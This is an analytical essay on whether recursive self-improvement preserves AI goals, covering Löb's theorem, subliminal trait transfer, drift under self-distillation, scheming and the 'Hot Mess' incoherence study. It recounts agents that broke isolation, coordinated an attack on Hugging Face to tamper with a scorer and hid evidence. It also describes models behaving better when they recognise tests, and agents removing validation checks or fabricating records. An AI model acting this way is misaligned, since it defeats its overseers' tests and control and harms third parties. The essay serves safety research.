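With p at 1% and r at 10%, the system's goals are right 91% of the time, regardless of the number of changes. But a strong reply in the thread argued that a bug in the part that decides on modifications may cause the system to mislabel bugs, so it may add more of them instead of removing the first. The repair mechanism has to retain the original goal and be protected from the corruption. The system must also do nothing irreversible during the 9% of the time when its goals are wrong.

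That leaves n, by which Yudkowsky meant the number of changes to code, not everything that a system learns. People keep most of their values through decades of learning, but they can't edit their own brains, so they are no guide to what happens when n is large. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine, and Steinhardt accepted this.

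The simplest way to keep n small would be to forbid self-modification. Several commenters thought such a ban was unlikely to last. A system that can run arbitrary calculations can write a better program and run that instead, and a system that doesn't modify itself may fall behind competitors that do.

### Proving that a successor is safe

Yudkowsky's MIRI colleagues Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed an alternative to testing in their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that developers need to understand precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and precisely why that system should solve it. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that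 searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but knowing about it allows someone to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. MIRI wanted a comparable theory of general intelligence, including a theory of how an agent can reason about another agent more intelligent than itself.

With such a theory, an AI could build a successor only after proving that the successor was safe, and the successor would follow the same rule. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents of this kind. It calls them tiling agents because each one approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which creates a repeating pattern.

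The straightforward version fails because of a theorem in logic. Let T be the axioms and rules that the first AI, the parent, uses in its proofs.

1. The parent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. Its successor will use the same T and the same rule.
2. The parent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will be cleverer and will meet situations that the parent can't foresee.
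3. So the parent has to argue in general terms. The successor will act only when T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the action will be safe.
4. To rely on this, the parent must prove in T, for each action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. The parent can therefore complete step 4 only for actions that it can already prove safe, and the point of the general argument was to cover the others.

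The theorem is less strange in the special case where P is the false statement 0 = 1. "If T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this statement would also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system strong enough to do arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, which is a famous result of Gödel's. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting failure of trust between an agent and its successors the Löbian obstacle.

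A parent can partly avoid this problem in two ways. It can often prove that a weaker set of axioms is sound, so it could trust a successor that uses them, but then each generation reasons with weaker axioms than the one before. It could also accept any successor that provably behaves exactly as the parent would. For example, if the successor differs only in sorting lists by merge sort instead of a slower method, the parent can prove that both methods return the same lists. This second approach does not help when the improvement is in the successor's judgement, because then it is supposed to behave differently.

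Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The obstacle therefore looks more like a problem with one kind of clean design than a barrier to all clean designs.

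A kludge has a problem even before Löb's theorem becomes relevant, because nobody can prove that a successor keeps a goal without first stating the goal, and a kludge has no explicit goal to state. Both versions of the theory assume an agent with an explicit goal and an explicit rule for choosing actions. The clean design's advantage is so far only theoretical, since nobody has built a general-purpose system to which these proofs would apply.

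### How developers make successors now

Developers usually pretrain a new language model from random weights instead of editing the old one, so the new model does not directly inherit its predecessor's goals and they have to align it afresh. The chance of a failure in any one generation may therefore be well above 1%, but that failure need not carry over to the next.

The number of generations is also small. Over 20 generations, a 1% risk each time, as in the table above, leaves an 82% chance that none goes wrong, but a 10% risk leaves only a 12% chance. For present systems, the weakest of Yudkowsky's assumptions is that nobody repairs anything. People test every generation and can withdraw a bad one, as OpenAI did within days when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

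AI is now doing more of this work itself. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) that AI already seems to be speeding up the making of the next model, though people are still needed for some of the steps. He asks whether this counts as recursive self-improvement. He also tried a small experiment as an ordinary user, giving an AI system a single general instruction to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated various changes with some success. The new model was far less capable than the one that built it, and Conitzer does not claim that today's AI could design a better successor alone.

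In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. The group soon found that they had to clarify what they meant by "recursive self-improvement", and he thinks they also had very different outcomes in mind.

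He considers an arrangement in which humans supply the hardware and approve each step, and AI does everything else. He doubts the approval would be worth much. A judge deciding on bail may never overrule a program that labels someone "high-risk", even though the judge knows the job and the program is fairly simple. It would be much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its own successor.

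The share of AI research that AI does is therefore a poor guide to p. People will catch many errors if they can still tell a good model from a bad one, even if AI writes nearly all the code. But they may catch few if AI writes the tests and judges the results, even if it does only a tenth of the work overall.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting each model from random weights protects it from earlier models' flaws only if nothing else carries them over. ChatGPT's goblins spread through reused outputs, but OpenAI could at least search for the word "goblin". In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model's traits can pass to another through data that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes the version of this research published in *Nature* in 2026, in which violent tendencies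 passed between models even though the training data never referred to violence.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators. They trained a "student" on these, without showing it the instruction about the animal, and asked it 50 differently worded questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with the model's standard system prompt, and up to 97.9% with a different one.

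Cloud's group explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights, according to Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the student has the starting weights, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change Δ that produces the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output number changes when each weight changes slightly. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Then:

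Δ · δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The product on the left is never negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pick up some of whatever else makes the teacher different. The result covers only a single small step, and it does not apply if the student and teacher began with different weights.

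The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. At "rank 8", the addition to a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in the table itself. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The researchers found no effect with dolphins or in Llama 3.1, and they call the effect an unstable channel. But Cloud's group had found strong and consistent effects when it trained models through OpenAI's commercial service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

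Related effects can occur between models that don't share weights. Jürß and Liò build on work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, who had a biased teacher model give concise answers to ordinary requests and then removed every explicit mention of the bias. Models from unrelated families still picked up the bias when trained on the remaining text, and none of the filters the researchers tried removed it reliably, even when the filter was given a description of the bias. Jürß and Liò also cite a result that is more worrying for anyone who trains new agents on the records of old ones. Chinmayi Dixit removed every harmful action from such records, but models trained on them became as misaligned as they did without the filtering.

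Jürß and Liò found that people can sometimes detect a bias in a whole dataset when they can't find it in any single answer. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for clean answers to the same requests, averaged the differences and looked for the closest words. This method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model had produced the data and 0.46 when they didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A developer checking data from its own earlier models would have the advantage of knowing which model produced it. Real data would be harder to check than these datasets, in which every answer came from a biased teacher and there was only one bias per dataset.

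### Drift in one direction

A series of changes can also push a model steadily in one direction, whereas Yudkowsky's formula treats each change as a separate risk. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had models learn repeatedly from themselves. At each step, the teacher was the current model with a short cue added to its prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student was the same model without the cue. Training moved the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and the updated student became the next teacher.

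The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. Neither cue made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. Yet after repeated training with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B, a model with 14 billion weights, complied with 97% of a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, up from 31%. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 26% to 94%. The models did as well as before on mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change. When a simulated user praised the model's refusals, compliance still rose, to as much as 64%. The problem was worse in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion weights.

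These are the worst results of each run, because the researchers reported the stage of training at which the model was most harmful. Harmless requests chosen to cause the drift did so, but random ones did not. There was no such rise with the cue "Do not help with my request". Each step was also a small adjustment to one model, a much smaller change than moving to a new generation.

The experiment does show how a series of small changes could get past a developer's tests. Suppose a developer rejects any version whose rate of harmful answers is more than five percentage points higher than the previous version's. A model that gets worse by two points at a time would pass 33 tests in a row on its way from 31% to 97%. Comparing every version with the original would catch the decline at the third step, but that requires an original that people trust and a test that still measures the right thing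 when the model has become much more capable.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that when a system revises how it chooses its successors, people must recheck any guarantee they established for the old method. It treats whether goals survive a long series of such revisions as an open question. No public experiment seems to have measured p across several generations of a frontier model, so any number put into Yudkowsky's formula for these systems is a guess.

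## Does messiness make an AI's failures less purposeful?

If nobody can give a kludgey AI a stable good goal, it may be unable to keep a stable bad one either. Similarly, Amodei suspected in 2013 that many AIs that might otherwise end the world would first make some disabling mistake. His example, in the transcript Open Philanthropy published, was an AI that trained in a virtual world, such as a game, and somehow broke out still holding false assumptions about how everything else works. He thought safety and working properly might therefore go together to some extent.

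Yudkowsky agreed that something like this had protected people for sixty years, because AIs had understood the world too poorly to destroy it. But an AI can work without being safe, so this protection weakens as AIs improve. He also thought that an AI with the goal of making paperclips could begin as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like beliefs and a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed. Steinhardt suspected that this disagreement was why they and Yudkowsky differed so much on whether people could build a powerful AI that served only as a tool. Yudkowsky thought that any sufficiently powerful system would compare possible paths and choose the one that led to a particular result.

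### Goals without a goal slot

Ten years later, Carlsmith (2023), in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, described two ways an AI could pursue goals. If its goal-directedness is clean, its thinking divides into a goal and an engine that uses a world model and an ability to plan to pursue whatever goal it is given. If it is messy, its purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations set off, so it is hard to say which parts are final goals and which are sub-goals, beliefs or skills.

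Carlsmith regards this as a spectrum and puts people somewhere in the middle. You may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar, but you can also plan a task you have never done. He expects AIs of roughly human ability to be similarly mixed. An AI that does many kinds of work needs a planning ability it can apply to new problems, but habits are quicker in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in another market.

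He was writing about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it has calculated that this will help it gain power later. Messiness makes scheming less likely in several ways. In a clean system, training could produce a schemer by changing only the goal, and the rest of the system would immediately start working toward the new one. A messy system has no separate goal to change, so training might have to alter many of its habits before scheming brought any benefit.

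A messy schemer might also be worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines two people applying to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. If an AI's values and skills are mixed together like this, training may favour a model that likes the task over one that is only pretending to.

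A schemer's good behaviour also has to depend on a calculation, because the schemer must drop it when the right moment comes. A helpful assistant could earn much of its reward from habit alone. Carlsmith thinks schemers may therefore need somewhat cleaner goal-directedness than other models, though he doesn't press the point. He also says that an AI with messy goals can still seek power, as people with messy goals do. His argument gives some reason to doubt that a kludgey AI would patiently deceive its makers for years, but much less reason to doubt that it could do harm on purpose.

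### Measuring consistency

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less as if they had a single goal. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he suggested that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An AI with 100 units of ability that applies only 10% of it coherently would still be twice as effective as a perfectly coherent AI with 5 units. So even on his theory, an incoherent AI can be dangerous if it is capable enough.

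Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of the theory on language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They ran each model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and their own average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total:

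error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct answer is 0. If one model answers 2 on every run, its average answer is 2, so bias² is 4, the variance is 0 and the error-incoherence is 0. If another model answers −2 on half its runs and 2 on the other half, its average answer is 0, so bias² is 0, the variance is 4 and the error-incoherence is 1. Both models have a total error of 4, but the first makes the same mistake every time, as a model with a wrong goal might, while the second's mistakes vary in direction between runs.

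For a set of questions, the researchers added up the variances and divided by the sum of the errors. They defined error differently for each kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. Two other formulas produced similar patterns. On programming tasks, they compared the set of tests a model's code passed with the full set.

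The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion weights. They answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about topics such as their own survival. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question unless they noted otherwise.

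### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions, in every task and frontier model they measured. Because models tend to reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. Error-incoherence was considerably higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

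Long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. A run might instead grow long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

Averaging several runs also reduces error-incoherence. If a model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 4/5, or 0.8. Averaging 32 independent runs divides the variance by 32, to 0.125, which lowers the error-incoherence to 0.125/1.125, or about 0.11. The researchers confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in this way. But averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

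The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy.

They found a clearer pattern in an artificial task, where they trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

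Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, they will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. They make an important exception for badly specified training. Bias includes any gap between what developers reward and what they want, and a more capable model will not close that gap by getting better at earning the reward. The researchers believed their own tasks had no serious gap of this kind, but they worry that where one exists, it will come to dominate the error as the other parts shrink. The reward for current models is a weighted sum that developers tune by trial and error, so this exception may cover many cases.

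### Do exam answers say anything about goals?

A model that gives five different answers to a chemistry question may simply be bad at chemistry, which is the main weakness in using the study to predict how a misaligned AI would behave. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes errors caused by a lack of ability from errors caused by what a system is inclined to do. The small transformers that missed the bottom of the bowl had no competing goal. Another reader thought the main result almost trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason for deliberate misbehaviour to increase at the same rate.

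The questions about survival are more relevant. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently nearly every time, which is some evidence against a fixed attitude on the subject. But a model's answers about being switched off may not predict what it would do.

RobertM also objected that error-incoherence measures a proportion. A model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001 scores almost exactly 1, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. He asked why that score should reassure anyone that the model wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. One of the study's authors replied, in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that this would still be a much better position to be in, because if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, the goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time.

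That reply does not hold if the failures are rare but alike. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 0, in most runs but gives 2 in a share q of them. The average is 2q, so bias² is 4q². The variance is 4q − 4q², the total error is 4q, and therefore:

error-incoherence = (4q − 4q²) / 4q = 1 − q

A model that does the same wrong thing in one run out of 100 scores 0.99. Its failures count as almost pure noise because they differ from its usual good behaviour, even though they are identical to one another. The author who replied to RobertM said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently achieve an outcome that people did not want. That is true only if the schemer acts on its goal in most of the measured runs, which a competent schemer would avoid.

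David Johnston, another commenter, gave probably the best defence of the study's relevance. If a model were generally very good at achieving things but had the wrong goal, it would usually know the best way to reach that goal and would take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. If a capable model's failures vary, this is some evidence that it isn't a competent agent with the wrong goal. He judged the evidence "extremely weak" but was glad that somebody had found a way to study the question.

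Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each option a third of the time, so its moves vary as much as a confused player's.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* challenges the result about reasoning length, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer runs on a question would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model answered it. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines at least three mechanisms, each with its own cause and remedy.

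The researchers conceded some of this. One of them wrote that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. They had not studied whether a model's errors within one long run are consistent. That is a serious omission, because an AI that pursued a wrong goal for a week in a single run could do great damage even if no other run pursued that goal. The researchers revised their blog post, and the current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

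The research was done in the summer of 2025, on models released that year. The link with reasoning length is the finding most likely to carry over to later models, since it appeared in models from three developers and on very different tasks. The findings about size are less secure because they depend mainly on models with at most 32 billion weights and on an artificial task. The author who defended the study argued that measurements on small systems have often predicted the performance of large ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments. This is a fair point about the total error, but a later model can work for days, and tests made up mostly of exam questions and short programming jobs don't show what its errors would look like over that time.

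### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together for several days on something nobody had asked them to do, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

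The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark. On 8 July one of these agents set up a shared message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had got the answers honestly. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool or tamper with the scorer, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that some agents had other motives, such as finding solutions to particular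 tasks or obtaining shared credentials.

This was much more organised than the hot-mess picture would suggest. One agent coordinated a large part of the research and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs on purpose, to get information for the rest of the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignments. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

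The agents didn't need a hidden long-term plan to do any of this. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite all their work to hide evidence from the scorer. The investigators describe agents with the narrow aim of getting a passing score, which they pursued far beyond the limits of the task. This looks very much like the exception Hägele and colleagues made for models that pursue what earns a reward instead of what their developers wanted. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so it is not certain that the rewards caused it. But the incident shows that a system can be purposeful enough to do serious harm without meeting Carlsmith's higher standard for a schemer.

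The findings have limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their account of motives relies heavily on the reasoning that the agents under study wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain why they acted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, so other models might behave differently.

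But it was not an isolated case. OpenAI has said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of leading companies' agents doing things users did not want, escaping from the environments meant to contain them or fabricating results. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

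Error-incoherence would have given little warning of the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if there were only 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. If these had been separate runs of one task, with every attacker doing the same wrong thing and every other agent behaving perfectly, the formula above would give an error-incoherence of 0.965. The real agents had different tasks and influenced one another, so this is only an illustration of how a measure of consistency across runs can make a large, organised attack look like noise.

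Hägele and colleagues' runs were also separate, whereas these agents could share what they found. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and if the agents can communicate, the rest can then use what it found. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. Variance between runs makes a single agent unreliable, but it may make a group of agents with a shared goal more effective, because it can help them search more widely for a way to reach that goal.

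## Can a messy system be made safe piece by piece?

OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by adding protections around its models and setting stricter requirements for training and releasing them, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes. It did not switch to a different kind of model. This approach is piecemeal safety, which means making a system safer through training, testing, monitoring and repair, without a design that guarantees safety. All developers of frontier models depend on it because none has such a design. People were arguing about whether it could work long before frontier models existed.

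### The case for imperfect measures

Fox and Sotala argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that people were going to build OpenCog and its rivals whether or not a theory of friendliness was ready, so somebody should work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. They also expected the future to surprise everyone, in which case a theory written for one kind of AI might be useless, while progress on making heuristic systems safer would still help. Yudkowsky liked to say that some problems require people to "shut up and do the impossible", and Fox and Sotala asked why making a heuristic AI safe shouldn't be one of those problems.

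The reader who later suggested that making a kludge safe might be "the less-impossible option" had much the same thought. Muehlhauser answered that people would find out whether it was mainly by researching friendliness and watching what everyone else built. He added that some of that research, especially on getting the right values into a system, would probably be useful for a kludge too.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more developed case in 2016. He called an AGI "prosaic" if its builders reach it with known methods and learn nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which now looks very cautious. He did not think that aligning such a system would be easy, and nobody had a method ready to implement. But he argued for starting at once, because he doubted that building the system would teach people much that made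 the problem easier. He also thought the work would be useful even if it failed. Developers who had strong evidence that nobody can align a prosaic AGI would know that they could not catch up on safety afterwards and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

Christiano hoped that aligning such a system would take a modest amount of work beyond building it. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano often reasoned as if training a system to do X produced a system that does X. Yudkowsky thought it produces a system that mostly does X, with many strange exceptions. If he is right about the exceptions, piecemeal safety depends on whether people can find and fix them before one does serious damage.

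### Does a plan with a 40% chance have almost none?

Yudkowsky replied that people who settle for a 40% chance never look closely enough to see that their real chance is near zero. He said he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance but that he knew had none.

This gives a good reason to distrust the 40%. Suppose someone has thought of two obstacles to a plan and gives it a 63% chance of getting past each, or about 40% for both. If there are another 18 equally difficult obstacles they haven't thought of, the plan's chance is 0.63²⁰, or about 0.01%.

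But someone's failure to study a problem closely shows only that their estimate is unreliable, not that the true figure is zero. To conclude that it is zero, Yudkowsky also has to claim that a closer look always turns up something fatal. He supported that claim with his experience of judging other people's ideas and with an argument that if every self-modification risks corrupting a system's goals, corruption becomes nearly certain over a billion of them. That argument works only if the risk at each change is large enough and nobody repairs the damage, and he established neither. Fox and Sotala thought that an intuitive estimate of 99% should usually be treated as 70%. Christiano argued that it is hard to show a problem can't be solved, because the claim covers every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. He thought the arguments against aligning prosaic AGI fell far short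 of the rigour this would take.

A reader who is 90% sure that Yudkowsky is right and the plan is hopeless, but otherwise accepts the 40% figure, should still give the plan a 4% chance. This is lower than the 10% that Fox and Sotala gave to a complete theory, so a project that could pursue only one of the two should choose the theory. But Fox and Sotala proposed pursuing both in parallel. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.96, or 13.6%.

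Yudkowsky also said only that he did not know how to make a "self-modifying heuristic soup" friendly once it was already improving itself explosively, so the partial success of safety training on present models is not a counterexample. But his practical advice applies to present models quite well. He told people who wanted to add safety to an existing AI to isolate a subproblem and ask how they could solve it and know that they had solved it.

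### How much three checks are worth

Most piecemeal plans rely on several defences. One reader of Fox and Sotala's post asked what the backup plan was if a proof of safety turned out to be wrong. Another answered that there should be many levels of security, so that one error doesn't bring down the whole system.

Suppose a developer runs three checks on every model, and each check misses 10% of serious failures. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of serious failures get past all three. If all three checks miss the same failures, 10% get past, the same as with one check.

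The truth usually lies in between. Let c be the share of failures that no check can catch, because something about them defeats every check, and suppose the checks catch or miss the others independently. Each check then misses a share q of those others, and since it misses 10% overall:

c + (1 − c)q = 0.1

The share of failures that gets past k checks is c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

| Number of checks (k) | Failures missed if c = 0 | Failures missed if c = 2% |
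|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

With c at only 2%, three checks miss about 20 times as many failures as they would if they were independent, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the combined miss rate below 2%. A fourth such check would therefore add almost nothing. A developer would gain far more from a check that can catch the failures the first three all miss.

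In the 2013 thread, one commenter argued that an AI must be less likely to beat two safety layers than one, unless the layers' failures are perfectly correlated or the layers weaken each other. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a single flaw that human designers had not imagined, so the failures would be almost perfectly correlated. The first accused him of giving the AI magical powers. A third agreed that several layers are safer than one but thought this was beside Yudkowsky's point. He took Yudkowsky to mean that if a system's goals are badly designed, all the layers together still provide too little safety to justify building it.

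Checks built separately by different people can still miss the same problems. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were mostly very reliable, but several of them failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some cases are harder for everyone.

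Different tests of a language model could fail for the same reason if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and real use, and auditor agents that keep changing a task to provoke bad behaviour. To compare models on realistic work, the company also has them continue recorded conversations while another model simulates the replies of any tools. A model that notices something artificial in a fixed test may well notice it in the simulated replies too. If it behaves differently when tested, both methods could give misleading results.

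Checks can also miss the same failure because nobody imagined it. If a developer writes its tests from failures it has already seen, and trains its monitors to look for those failures, both will tend to miss the same new one. A check also becomes weaker evidence once developers train against it. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, they may have removed the fault, or only the signs of it that the test detects.

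### What training against bad behaviour has achieved

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published one of the best-documented attempts to train away a specific kind of misconduct. They targeted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before acting, about a written set of principles against such behaviour, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3.

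This large improvement carried over to situations outside the training set. But the models noticed that they were being tested, and this affected the result. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of a test, and more when they made it less aware.

Suppose a trained model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the tests it does not recognise. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%. In real work, if it never thinks it is being tested, the rate would be 4%, ten times as high.

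The effect sometimes runs the other way. OpenAI describes a more recent study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A test score can therefore help in choosing between two models even if it gives the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but it isn't enough to decide whether either is safe.

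Some developers train a general character instead of targeting one kind of misconduct at a time. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants. Sharan Maiya and colleagues ran a small public test of this approach in *Open Character Training* (2025), giving three openly available models 11 characters, each based on its own constitution. The trained characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by instructions or by directly adjusting the models' activations, and the training had little effect on general ability. Emergent misalignment suggests that different kinds of bad conduct are closely connected inside a network. If the same is true of good conduct, shaping the whole character may be more efficient than patching one habit after another.

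However, the method instils whatever the document describes (one of the 11 characters was malevolent), so someone still has to get the document right. The models were also small and tested in conversation, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that works alone for days. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over very long runs, and a written principle has little effect on a model that no longer remembers it.

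Repairs may also become easier. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers (AI systems that do the research themselves) had mitigated ten alignment failures. Automation can help find failures too. OpenAI's auditor agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Easier search and repair count against the strong version of the second premise only if they also find and fix the failures that all the checks share.

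### Repair and recurrence

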